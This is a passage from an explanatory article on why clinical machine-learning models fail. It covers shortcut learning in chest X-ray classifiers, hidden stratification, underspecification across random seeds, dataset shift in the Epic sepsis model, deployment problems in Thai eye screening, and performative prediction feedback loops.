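When pneumonia rates were equal at the two training hospitals, the network did about as well in Indiana as it did at those hospitals. The further apart the rates were, the better its results looked at the training hospitals and the worse they were in Indiana. The Indiana figures are rough, because only 39 of the images there showed pneumonia. Training at a single hospital may not avoid the problem. A network could tell without error whether a Mount Sinai image came from an inpatient ward or the emergency department, and pneumonia was more common on the wards.

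During the COVID-19 pandemic, many developers took all their positive X-rays from one source and all their negative ones from another, so any difference between the sources predicted the disease perfectly. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt a model of this kind, using positive images from scientific publications and assorted websites and negative images from the NIH. They trained a second model on images from hospitals in one region of Spain, a combination they expected to be safer. They report AUROCs above 0.99 on held-out images from each model's own sources, but only 0.70 to 0.76 on images from the other model's sources. Chance is 0.5, so the models lost about half of their apparent skill or more.

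The researchers then replaced the left-right marker on a negative image with one from a positive image, and the model's estimated probability of COVID-19 rose from about one in a million to about one in two. Fewer than one in a hundred random patches of the same size had as large an effect.

External validation, which means testing a model at a site that was not involved in building it, exposes a shortcut only if the shortcut fails there. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could also recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam at unfamiliar hospitals. If either is correlated with COVID-19 at both sites, a model can use it and still pass the test. The researchers concluded that real signs of disease accounted for only a minority of their models' performance. DeGrave told Imaging Technology News that clinical use of such models was rare or nonexistent, so they probably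 did little harm to patients.

### Patients hidden in the average

Some shortcuts work at every hospital and fail only for certain patients. In a pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, air leaks into the space between the lung and the chest wall. Doctors commonly treat it with a chest drain, a tube that is easy to see on an X-ray. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) reports that a radiologist reviewed the mistakes of a network trained on the NIH images and noticed that many of the pneumothorax cases it had missed had no drain.

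The radiologist then labelled the test images by hand. The network's AUROC for pneumothorax was 0.87 overall, but 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without one. About 80% of the cases had a drain, so the overall figure mostly reflected them. Those patients were already being treated. The network performed worse on patients without a drain, who most needed a diagnosis because an untreated pneumothorax can kill.

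Oakden-Rayner and colleagues use the term "hidden stratification" for unlabelled subgroups on which a model may do badly. This can happen even when the model hasn't learned a shortcut. A model for hip fractures had an AUROC of 0.994 and found 98.1% of all fractures, but only 90.0% of the subtle ones. Just 38 of the 643 fractures were subtle, so missing some of them hardly affected the overall rate.

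Their paper compares three ways to find such subgroups. Experts can list and label the important ones in advance, but they may not think of all of them. They can instead search the model's errors for patterns, as the radiologist did, though a rare subgroup may produce too few errors to notice. Third, an algorithm can cluster the cases by the model's internal features, so that researchers can compare error rates between clusters. This worked well for pneumothorax, where 17% of the cases in the high-error cluster had drains, compared with 84% in the low-error cluster. But on a set of bone and joint X-rays, the clusters barely separated the subgroups the researchers already knew about.

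### Large pretrained models

Developers train many newer medical models on large collections of images and reports, then adapt them to particular tasks. Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) examined one such model, MedCLIP, in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*. They trained simple classifiers on the internal features of its unchanged image network to detect pneumothorax in the NIH images. The AUROC was 0.840 for patients with drains and 0.812 for those without, a far smaller gap than in the 2019 study.

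This doesn't show that MedCLIP relies less on drains. The researchers also divided the patients without pneumothorax by whether they had a drain, and a drain cannot help a model rank two patients who both have one. The drain labels were also unreliable. An algorithm had produced those for patients without pneumothorax, and three of the five images the researchers checked by eye showed a drain despite the label "no drain".

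Other evidence also suggests shortcuts. MedCLIP's estimates were overconfident, and in the later layers of the network its confidence differed between patients with and without drains. Pedersen and colleagues also cite an earlier test in which six related models did better on X-rays with drains than on those without. Pretraining has evidently not removed the problem, but the MedCLIP results do not establish how large it is. The image network they tested has an older design, so newer designs might behave differently.

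### Underspecification

Training data do not always determine which pattern a model will learn. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) begins with a simple case, forecasting an epidemic. Each infected person infects others at a rate β and stays infectious for D days. While almost everyone is still susceptible, infections grow at the rate β − 1/D. This rate is 0.2 per day if β is 0.3 and D is 10, but also if β is 0.7 and D is 2, so early case numbers fit both pairs equally well. In the standard model, however, the share of the population infected at once peaks at 30% with the first pair and below 5% with the second.

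Large neural networks have millions of adjustable numbers and leave many such choices open, so accidents of the training procedure settle them. One such accident is the random seed, from which the computer generates the model's starting values. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image network, that differed only in their seeds. The copies were interchangeable by the usual standard, accuracy on held-out photographs from the ImageNet benchmark, which averaged 75.9% with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points.

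The researchers then ran stress tests, which use inputs chosen to reveal a particular weakness in a model. On heavily pixelated versions of the photographs, average accuracy fell to 19.7%, and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points, more than twenty times its previous value. A network's result on the ordinary test did little to predict its result on the pixelated images.

They found the same thing in a hospital task. Using records from 703,782 US veterans, they trained 15 models (three designs with five random seeds each) to predict acute kidney injury up to 48 hours ahead. Doctors diagnose the condition from a blood test that most patients have in the morning, but patients who need closer watching also have it at other hours. The time of a test therefore partly reflects how worried the staff are. When the researchers shifted the recorded times and removed unrelated blood tests, performance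 fell and varied more from model to model. Two models that differed only in their seeds mostly changed their decisions for different patients or at different times.

The seed also matters in pretraining. D'Amour and colleagues pretrained the language model BERT five times and adapted each version to its tasks 20 times. All 100 models did about equally well at judging how similar two sentences are. But their gender associations for various jobs correlated with the real share of women in those jobs to different degrees, from 0.3 to 0.7. On a second task, models with the same pretraining tended to resemble one another, so a developer who adapts someone else's pretrained model may inherit such a tendency without ordinary tests revealing it. The COVID-19 team audited hundreds of models to account for this kind of variation, according to Physics World's *Machine learning models that detect COVID-19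 on chest X-rays are not suitable*.

Some shortcuts improve the test score, and underspecification does not explain those. Dermatologists sometimes draw ink marks around skin lesions they judge to be cancerous. The marks can carry information missing from the rest of the picture, so a model that ignores them will score lower on held-out data, and every well-trained model will tend to use them. With underspecification, some equally accurate model lacks the fault, so developers lose no accuracy by choosing that model. In a preliminary experiment, for example, a kidney model trained without any record of the time did just as well on the ordinary test. Training several copies with different seeds can help distinguish the two cases, since a fault that varies widely between copies is probably not needed for a high test score.

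### Remedies and what they miss

Doctors could spot the asthma pattern in a readable model because they knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. A readable model helps less when experts have no firm expectation. Caruana and colleagues' model also predicted a lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. The researchers suspected that these patients, too, had received earlier and more aggressive care, but they could not confirm it from the graphs alone. As with the gendered terms in Amazon's tool, deleting a suspicious input and retraining may not be enough if related inputs, such as wheezing, remain. Inspecting a model this way also requires inputs that are meaningful on their own, which single pixels are not.

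Developers can also change the training data. In the experiment by Zech and colleagues, equal pneumonia rates removed most of the advantage of recognising the hospital, although the developers would have seen only a drop in their test score. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* cautions that more data do not necessarily help, but that more accurately annotated and less biased data can. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that each look for one kind of shortcut. The networks found telltale differences in sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, an open collection assembled by computer scientists, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals. A clean result covers only the shortcuts that someone thought to look for. DeGrave and colleagues wrongly expected their Spanish data to be safer from shortcuts.

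Developers can also train a model to ignore a feature they know is misleading. *An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs* (2020) reports that a network trained to disregard whether the X-ray beam entered from the front or the back performed better at outside hospitals. This method works only for features the developers have already identified. In *MIMM-X* (2025), Fay, Reguigui and colleagues report separating several misleading correlations at once, in both MRI scans and X-rays.

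Training for the worst-off group replaces the average error with the error in whichever group has the highest. The algorithm looks for the model that minimises

max over g of E[ℓ(f(X), Y) | G = g]

where G is the group a patient belongs to. If pneumothorax without a drain is one of the groups, a network can no longer make up for its errors there by doing well on the patients with drains. But somebody has to define the groups first. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) points out that failures often do not line up with the attributes that hospitals record. Some variants need fewer group labels because they give more weight to cases that the model gets wrong, though a case may be hard simply because its label is wrong.

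The last approach is to inspect what a trained model uses. DeGrave and colleagues identified the left-right markers with saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect the output, and confirmed the finding by editing the images. Such maps are less useful when the clue is spread across the whole image, as the traces of the hospital were. Clustering may also miss the differences that matter. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) notes that training pushes networks to discard variation irrelevant to the task, so these differences may not appear in their internal features.

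AI agents can take over part of the search for misleading features. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) breaks down the internal signals of a pretrained X-ray model into 12,288 features and keeps the 120 that best separate pneumothorax from other images. It then has a language model rate how likely each one is to be misleading, and uses the highest-rated features to adjust what the X-ray model relies on. This requires no labels for chest drains, but it will miss any feature that the language model mistakes for a real sign of disease. Little is known about how shortcuts work inside these models. *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (2026) calls shortcuts well documented as behaviour, but its researchers knew of no earlier work that had traced one to a specific mechanism inside a medical vision transformer, a newer type of image network.

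Because of underspecification, D'Amour and colleagues advise treating a stress test as evidence about one trained model, not about the method that produced it. A hospital that installs a vendor's retrained version would therefore have to repeat these checks, even if the vendor had changed only the random seed.

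## When the place of use differs from the place of training

A model that does well on its developers' data can fail at another hospital, or at the same hospital a few years later. The usual cause is distribution shift between the training data and the data met in use. It takes three forms, which are easiest to tell apart by writing the joint probability of the inputs X and the outcome Y in two ways:

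P(X, Y) = P(X) · P(Y | X) = P(Y) · P(X | Y)

- The inputs change (covariate shift): P(X) changes but P(Y | X) does not. The invented hospital's new transplant unit, with its unusual patients, is an example.
- The outcome becomes more or less common (label shift): P(Y) changes but P(X | Y) does not. Serious infections double in winter, but infected patients look the same as in summer.
- The relation between the two changes (concept shift): P(Y | X) changes. Surgeons begin giving preventive antibiotics, so a given temperature means a lower risk of infection than before.

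These forms need different repairs. If only the inputs change, a model that has learned the true relation stays correct. But its training data contained few patients like the new ones, so its estimates for them may be poor. If only the frequency of the outcome changes, every patient's odds change by the same factor:

new odds = old odds × [π₂ / (1 − π₂)] ÷ [π₁ / (1 − π₁)]

Here π₁ and π₂ are the old and new base rates. When infections rise from 3% to 6% of patients, a score of 0.20 should become 0.34. The AUROC stays the same, and developers can correct every score by multiplying its odds by the same factor. A change in the relation between inputs and outcomes is the hardest to repair, because developers need fresh data with known outcomes to learn the new relation.

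Hospitals usually face several forms of dataset shift, a mismatch between the data a system was trained on and the data it receives in use, at once. In *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021) group the causes into changes in technology, in population and setting, and in behaviour. A routine update to record-keeping software can change how an input is defined. Higher payments for sepsis have led hospitals to document the diagnosis more often. After a celebrity's illness makes the news, people with few or no symptoms may come in for tests.

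Conditions can change enough over a decade to make a model less accurate. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* tests a sepsis model, trained on intensive-care patients from 2008 to 2010, on patients from 2017 to 2019. Among 100 of the later patients, 11 of whom have sepsis, the model would miss one more case and raise seven more false alarms than expected from its performance in the earlier period.

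### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018, Epic Systems, whose software holds the patient records of a large share of US hospitals, released a model to predict sepsis. Version 1 is a logistic regression that uses a patient's record to calculate a score from 0 to 100 and updates the score several times an hour. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* reports that the model's data came from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83, and hundreds of hospitals adopted the model.

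*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested a sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, which had supplied none of the training data. The AUROC was 0.63. With an alert threshold of 6, the model flagged 6,971 stays (18%), of which 843 involved sepsis, so about seven alerts in eight were false. It missed 1,709 of the 2,552 stays with sepsis (67%). Only 183 of the patients it caught had not received timely antibiotics, and an alert could have helped these patients most.

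Epic replied that a higher threshold would suit nurses and attending physicians, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. A higher threshold would reduce false alerts, but the model would miss even more sepsis cases, and its AUROC would still be 0.63.

Shift may explain only part of the gap, because Epic and the Michigan researchers defined sepsis differently. Epic used billing codes, whereas the researchers also required clinical signs that established when sepsis began. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but its definition was imprecise and had little clinical meaning.

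Even within a single network of nine hospitals, the AUROC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) combines these figures with two from Michigan. The pooled AUROC was 0.65, and every site fell below Epic's range. At the two hospitals with the lowest AUROCs, 12% of stays involved sepsis, compared with 4% and 5% at the two with the highest. A difference in sepsis rates alone does not change the AUROC, so the hospitals' patients must have differed in other ways as well. Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse where more patients had cancer or several illnesses, perhaps because sepsis is harder to distinguish in people who are already very sick.

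### Predictions made after doctors suspect sepsis

Version 1 also had label leakage, a weakness in which a model's inputs contain traces of the outcome that would not yet exist when a prediction is useful. Version 1 used antibiotics as an input, and doctors give antibiotics to patients they think have sepsis.

Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis at noon, orders blood cultures and starts antibiotics. At 12:20 the patient's score rises from 3 to 9, and at 12:55 the patient meets the formal criteria for sepsis. An evaluation that takes the highest score before 12:55 counts this as a correct prediction made 35 minutes ahead, even though the doctor learned nothing from the score.

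Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured how much the timing of predictions matters. For 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan, they recorded when clinicians first ordered antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a test for lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood in severe sepsis. In 85% of sepsis cases, one of these orders came before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. They then scored the same model three times, counting fewer predictions each time.

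| Predictions counted | AUROC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before the first order as well | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The first figure, an AUROC of 0.87, is higher than any Epic had reported, and the last is no better than chance. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) misreads the 0.87 as a detection rate, saying that the model correctly identified high-risk patients 87% of the time. The model flagged 79% of the sepsis cases, many of them after the diagnosis was obvious.

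Leakage explains only part of the fall from 0.62 to 0.47. Models also have less information early in a stay. The records of sepsis patients held a median of 22 laboratory and medication orders when clinicians first acted, compared with 79 when the patients met the criteria. Kamran and colleagues built a simple model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, without any orders. Its AUROC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51, so neither model gives a hospital useful warning before its doctors suspect sepsis. Early prediction is therefore harder even without order data, and the Epic model's dependence on clinicians' actions probably explains only the additional loss.

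Leakage also makes a model more sensitive to shift. A body temperature means much the same in any hospital, but staff in one may order cultures for every fever while staff in another wait. Finlayson and colleagues warn that new sets of standard orders, or changes in their timing, can heavily affect a model's output.

### What version 2 repaired

Epic released version 2 of its sepsis model in 2022. It uses gradient-boosted trees, which add up many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors of the earlier ones. Its target is sepsis as defined by Sepsis-3, an international clinical definition that requires both a suspected infection and worsening organ function, whereas version 1 used billing codes. Hospitals can also retrain the model on their own records, which addresses shift directly. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using version 2, while more than 100 organisations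 still used version 1.

Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed 227,091 hospital stays and emergency visits at four US health systems after each had switched to version 2 of the model. All four had tuned it to their own patients. Version 1 kept running in the background, so the researchers could compare the two on the same people. Version 2 did better at every site and every threshold, with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for version 1.

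Most of the leakage also seems to be gone in version 2. When the researchers counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, a culture or lactate, the AUROC was still between 0.80 and 0.90. In the cases version 2 caught, its score typically crossed the threshold 1.4 to 7.1 hours before clinicians acted, depending on the site.

Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) partly agree in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. They ran a locally trained version 2 at the nine hospitals of Mass General Brigham, without showing its scores to clinicians. Removing predictions made after the first blood culture or antibiotic order did not lower the AUROC for Sepsis-3, but removing those made after the first lactate order lowered it from 0.89 to 0.75. The paper's discussion reports no significant degradation, which fits the first result better than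 the second.

At the other four health systems, the same test for lactate lowered the AUROC by at most 0.02. The difference may come from the patients left in the comparison. At Mass General Brigham, a measure of precision rose while the AUROC fell, which would happen if the remaining patients were sicker and harder to rank. But version 2 still uses medication as an input, so some leakage remains possible.

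Neither study can rule out leakage in the target itself. Under Sepsis-3, an infection counts as suspected only if clinicians took a culture and gave antibiotics. A patient whose sepsis nobody recognised or treated is therefore labelled as not having it, as in the invented hospital. A warning system should help these patients most, but an AUROC measured against this definition cannot show whether version 2 finds them.

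### What version 2 left unrepaired

Results differed widely across the four health systems in the study by Wong, Currey and colleagues, even after the researchers tuned the model's threshold at each system so that it caught 60% of the cases there.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUROC per stay | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
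| Threshold for 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Positive predictive value per stay | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| AUROC per prediction, sepsis within 4 hours | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Positive predictive value per prediction, sepsis within 4 hours | 2% | 2% | 4% | 2% |

A hospital cannot simply copy another hospital's threshold. Michigan would catch fewer than 60% of its cases if it adopted Emory's threshold of 37, and Emory would get many more false alerts if it adopted Michigan's threshold of 14.

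The high AUROCs at Emory and MetroHealth are partly due to short visits. Half of the visits there lasted about five hours or less, whereas the median at Michigan and Oregon was roughly a day. Short visits can raise the AUROC because most patients who go home from the emergency department are easy to rank below someone with sepsis. In Dutta and colleagues' data, 68% of patients went home this way, and the AUROC was 0.89 for all visits but only 0.75 for patients admitted through the emergency department. When the researchers evaluated individual predictions, the AUROC was 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on the wards and 0.76 in intensive care.

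Sepsis Watch, a model from Duke University's health system, had AUROCs between 0.906 and 0.960 at four sites of another health system (Valan, Prakash and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*). A model can therefore move to a new health system without its performance collapsing. But all four sites were emergency departments, so the result does not show how Sepsis Watch would perform on the wards of a cancer hospital.

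The last two rows of the table come from a different kind of evaluation. A per-stay evaluation checks whether the score crossed the threshold at any time before sepsis began, but a nurse who gets an alert needs to know whether sepsis is near. If only sepsis that began within four hours after a score counted, staff would have had to check between 24 and 69 alerts to find one case. The range was 21 to 35 over 12 hours and 4 to 8 over the whole stay. The same model can therefore be tolerable for putting patients on a watch list but nearly useless for calling someone to the bedside.

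Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, explain why per-stay results overstate a model's performance. In their per-stay analysis of 31,951 hospitalisations at Tufts Medicine, they took each sepsis patient's highest score from the eight hours before onset, which excluded earlier false alerts. For everyone else, they took the highest score from the whole stay, but the median stay for these patients was only 4.7 hours, which left little time for a false alert.

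The Tufts researchers used version 2 without local tuning and with Epic's suggested starting threshold of 25. The AUROC fell from 0.86 per stay to 0.62 per prediction, and the positive predictive value fell from 14.5% to 4%, or 24 false alerts for every true one. The 0.62 is well below the figures in the table. A likely reason is that Tuttle and colleagues calculated the AUROC separately for each hour of the stay and then averaged the results. Under this method, giving every patient higher scores in the first hours, when most sepsis begins, does not raise the AUROC. Lack of tuning is a less likely reason, because the per-stay result was as good as at the tuned sites.

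Staff can start to ignore alerts when there are so many, so hospitals often silence further alerts for a patient for some hours after the first. Wong, Currey and colleagues recommend this but note that it cannot make the alerts more accurate. In a simulation at Tufts, silencing alerts for eight hours lowered the AUROC per prediction to 0.53, close to chance. Many patients who later developed sepsis had set off a false alert early on, which silenced a later alert that would have been correct.

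Version 2's scores are also unreliable in the first hour of a visit if no blood count is available, so Epic advises hospitals to disregard them. Between 10% and 30% of sepsis cases at the four health systems met the criteria for sepsis in that first hour, and the researchers left these cases out of all the figures above.

### Three definitions of sepsis

Dutta and colleagues also tested how much the results depend on the definition of sepsis by applying three definitions to the same 198,494 visits. SEP-1 is the definition the US government uses to grade hospitals' sepsis care, and the Adult Sepsis Event is one the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention designed for surveillance.

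| Definition | Cases | AUROC | Positive predictive value | Median warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | 5,832 | 0.89 | 11.4% | 3.4 hours |
| SEP-1 | 2,366 | 0.94 | 6.8% | 4.5 hours |
| Adult Sepsis Event | 3,881 | 0.85 | 5.9% | 1.4 hours |

Changing the definition of sepsis has the same effect as a change in the relation between inputs and outcome, even though the patients are the same. The model ranked patients best under SEP-1, a definition it was not trained on. But its alerts were right less often under SEP-1 than under Sepsis-3, because SEP-1 counts fewer than half as many cases. A hospital could therefore accurately report the change of definition as an improvement or a deterioration, depending on which measure it used.

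Different definitions also limit what we can conclude from comparing papers. Version 1 scored 0.63 at Michigan and version 2 scored 0.89 in Massachusetts, but the patients and definitions were different. The comparison of both versions on the same patients at four health systems is much better evidence that version 2 is an improvement.

### Whether patients do better

A better AUROC matters only if patients benefit, and the four-system study did not examine their outcomes. The main evidence from 2026 is *Real-world impact of a sepsis early detection model integrated into clinical workflow*, which compares one health system before and after clinicians could see Epic's scores. The researchers trained models on 86,884 earlier encounters to estimate what would have happened in 14,254 later ones without the scores. Inpatient mortality was 1.21%, against an expected 1.82%. Prolonged stays and antibiotic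 use were also lower than expected.

The effect is too large to credit to the alerts alone. It amounts to a third of all inpatient deaths, and according to Kamran and colleagues, sepsis contributes to about one in three US hospital deaths, so the alerts would have had to prevent nearly all the deaths involving sepsis. The later period also ran only from late August to late December and missed most of the winter, whereas the earlier one covered more than a year. The expected figure of 1.82% was predicted from older data and holds only if nothing else about the patients or their care had changed.

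An earlier randomised trial gives firmer evidence, though for version 1 of the Epic Sepsis Model. The trial took place in the emergency department of MetroHealth in Cleveland, according to Contagion's *Prospective Real-World Study Finds Epic Sepsis Model Speeds Antibiotics*. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a review, gives results for 598 patients with sepsis. The alert group received antibiotics after a median of 2.3 hours, against 3.0 in the comparison group, and spent 24.1 of the following 28 days alive and out of hospital, against 22.5.

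A model with a poor record elsewhere may therefore have helped at MetroHealth. It suited the emergency department there better than it suited Michigan's wards. Dutta and colleagues cite an AUROC of 0.77 for version 1 in that department. The alert also went to a pharmacist, who may have sped up antibiotic treatment, and the trial cannot separate that effect from the model's. Kamran and colleagues cite another study of Epic's model that found no improvement in the time to antibiotics. No randomised result yet shows whether version 2's higher AUROC saves lives.

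### Michigan switches off its alerts

In April 2020, three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 patient, the University of Michigan's hospital paused its sepsis alerts after nurses reported more of them than they could handle. Finlayson and colleagues, one of whom chaired the hospital committee responsible, attribute the problem to a change in how fever related to bacterial sepsis. Before the pandemic, a fever in a hospital patient often pointed to a bacterial infection, but now many feverish patients had a virus.

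Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted sepsis alerts in four health systems, including Michigan's. The share of patients with an alert on a given day rose from 9% three weeks before the first COVID-19 case to 21% three weeks after it. Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so there were 35% fewer patients and those who remained were sicker. This shift in patients alone changes the model's inputs, even if the relationship between fever and sepsis stays the same.

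The fall in patient numbers cannot explain the whole rise, however. Even if none of the missing patients would have set off an alert, the original 953 alerts a day would have equalled only 14% of the 6,634 remaining patients. Instead there were 1,363 alerts a day, and the additional ones came from new patients or from patients whose condition had worsened.

That study did not measure the model's accuracy, so it is unclear whether these alerts were wrong. COVID-19 can cause organ failure, and some of the alerts may have identified patients in real danger. But the hospital's response to an alert was designed for bacterial sepsis, so even a correct alert could prompt the wrong treatment. The nurses' complaints were enough for Michigan to act without first determining which form of shift had occurred. Michigan Medicine's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* records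 that the number of alerts had come to feel untenable.

### Eye screening in Thai clinics

Shift can also make a system unusable even when it gives few wrong answers. Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina that can lead to blindness, and Thailand has too few specialists to check everyone with diabetes. Google developed a model that detects the condition in photographs of the eye, and its sensitivity and specificity were above 90% in earlier tests. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede et al., 2020) describes observations of nurses at 11 Thai clinics as they began to use the model.

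The developers designed the system to reject images too poor to assess reliably. In the first six months it rejected 393 of 1,838 images, or 21%. A sharp photograph needs a wide pupil, which requires a dark room, and only two of the clinics had a screening room that staff could darken. Some rejected images had a little blur or a dark corner, and the nurses could see no sign of disease in them. The system still referred those patients to a specialist, which could mean a journey on another day and lost wages. Some nurses discouraged patients from taking part. Slow internet connections added to the delays, because each image had to be uploaded before the system could assess it.

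Rejecting poor images is a sensible way to handle a change in the inputs, since a guess could leave a patient untreated. But it replaces a possible error with a burden on the patient, which the usual accuracy figures leave out. The earlier results covered only images good enough to assess, much as version 2's AUROC at Michigan covers only the 70% of sepsis cases that remained after the first-hour exclusion. The retinopathy team changed the procedure instead of the model, so that eye specialists would review rejected images with the patient's records before anyone had to travel.

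## When predictions change the outcomes they predict

Besides outside causes such as a pandemic or a badly lit screening room, a system's own predictions can alter its data, because people act on them and their actions affect what happens next. Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025) explain in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* that a forecast of rain has no effect on the weather, but a forecast that oil will cost $20 more next week may lead people to buy at once, which moves the price.

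Such feedback loops take three main forms:

- A self-fulfilling prediction makes its own outcome more likely. If doctors withhold treatment from patients whom a model expects to die, more of them die.
- A self-defeating prediction makes its outcome less likely. The invented hospital's alerts do this when they prompt early antibiotics.
- Biased data collection changes which outcomes people record. If a model sends police officers to one district, they find offences there and miss similar ones elsewhere.

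All three can mislead anyone who tests the system on new data, and retraining can build the error into the next version.

### Retraining on data the model has changed

The theory of machine learning usually assumes that a model's data come from a fixed distribution. In 2020 Perdomo and colleagues dropped this assumption in a framework they named performative prediction. They write D(θ) for the distribution of inputs and outcomes that arises once people use a model with parameters θ. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, express the average error in terms of two models:

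J(φ, θ) = E[ℓ(X, Y, θ)], with X and Y drawn from D(φ)

Here φ is the model in use, which shapes the data, θ is the model under evaluation, and ℓ is the penalty for its errors. An organisation that keeps retraining on its latest data replaces each model θₜ with the θ that minimises J(θₜ, θ).

Suppose the organisers of a street market forecast attendance in hundreds of visitors. A higher forecast attracts more stallholders, who attract more visitors, so average attendance is 10 + 0.5θ, where θ is the forecast. The organisers first forecast 0 and see an average of 10. They then retrain by making each observed average the next forecast. Forecasting 10 produces an average of 15, and forecasting 15 produces 17.5. Each round halves the remaining distance to 20. A forecast of 20 produces an average of 20, so retraining leaves it unchanged.

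If the coefficient is 1.5 instead of 0.5, the forecasts grow without limit, starting 10, 25, 47.5, 81.25. With a coefficient of exactly 1, they rise by 10 every round. A negative coefficient describes a self-defeating forecast, as when people stay away because they expect a crowd. At −0.5, the forecasts start 10, 5, 7.5, 6.25 and approach 6.67, alternating above and below it, while at −1.5 the swings get larger each round.

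The general condition that guarantees convergence is

εβ / γ < 1

ε limits how far the data distribution moves when the model's parameters change by one unit. β limits how strongly a change in the data affects the slope of the penalty, and γ is the least amount by which the penalty curves around its minimum. Retraining settles down if the data react weakly enough to the model. In the market, with a penalty of ½(Y − θ)², both β and γ are 1, so the condition only requires a coefficient between −1 and 1.

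A model at which retraining settles is performatively stable, meaning that no other model has a lower error on the data that the stable model produces. A performatively optimal model minimises J(θ, θ), the error of each model on its own data, and the two can differ. Suppose visitor numbers also become more erratic as the forecast rises, with a variance of 2θ. The stable forecast of 20 is right on average and has a mean squared error of 40. A forecast of 16 produces an average of 18, so it is usually too low, but its mean squared error is 2² + 32 = 36, the smallest possible. Retraining would move the forecast from 16 to 18, then to 19, and back towards 20.

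A model can also be calibrated on the outcomes it brings about and still have the highest possible error, as *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) proves. For example, if a bank run happens with exactly the probability that a trusted forecaster announces, forecasts of 0%, 50% and 100% are all calibrated. Forecasts of 0% and 100% are always right, while a forecast of 50% has the largest expected squared error. Neither calibration error nor squared error measures whether a bank run is good or bad for anyone.

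### Models that stay accurate by harming patients

Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues prove in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2025) that a hospital can harm patients by using a model and still see the model's AUROC rise. In their hypothetical example, a medical centre gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer. Because the therapy has side effects, the centre decides to treat only the patients with the longest expected survival. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast a tumour is growing. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so the centre stops treating them. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiation, so the centre now withholds treatment from the patients it would help.

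Suppose that 60 of 100 patients with slow-growing tumours survive six months, with or without radiotherapy. Of 100 patients with fast-growing tumours, 40 survive with radiotherapy and 20 without it. While everyone gets radiotherapy, a model that predicts survival from tumour growth has an AUROC of 0.60, counting ties as half. When the centre starts using the model to withhold radiotherapy from patients with fast-growing tumours, 20 more patients die within six months. The AUROC rises to 0.71 because the two groups' survival rates are further apart.

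Van Amsterdam and colleagues work out when a change in AUROC signals harm. They assume that the model uses one yes-or-no feature, that doctors previously treated either everyone or no one, and that the mix of patients stays the same.

| Whom doctors treat under the model | Whom they treated before | If the AUROC rises | If the AUROC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with a good prognosis | Everyone | Harm | Benefit |
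| Patients with a good prognosis | No one | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients with a poor prognosis | Everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients with a poor prognosis | No one | Harm | Benefit |

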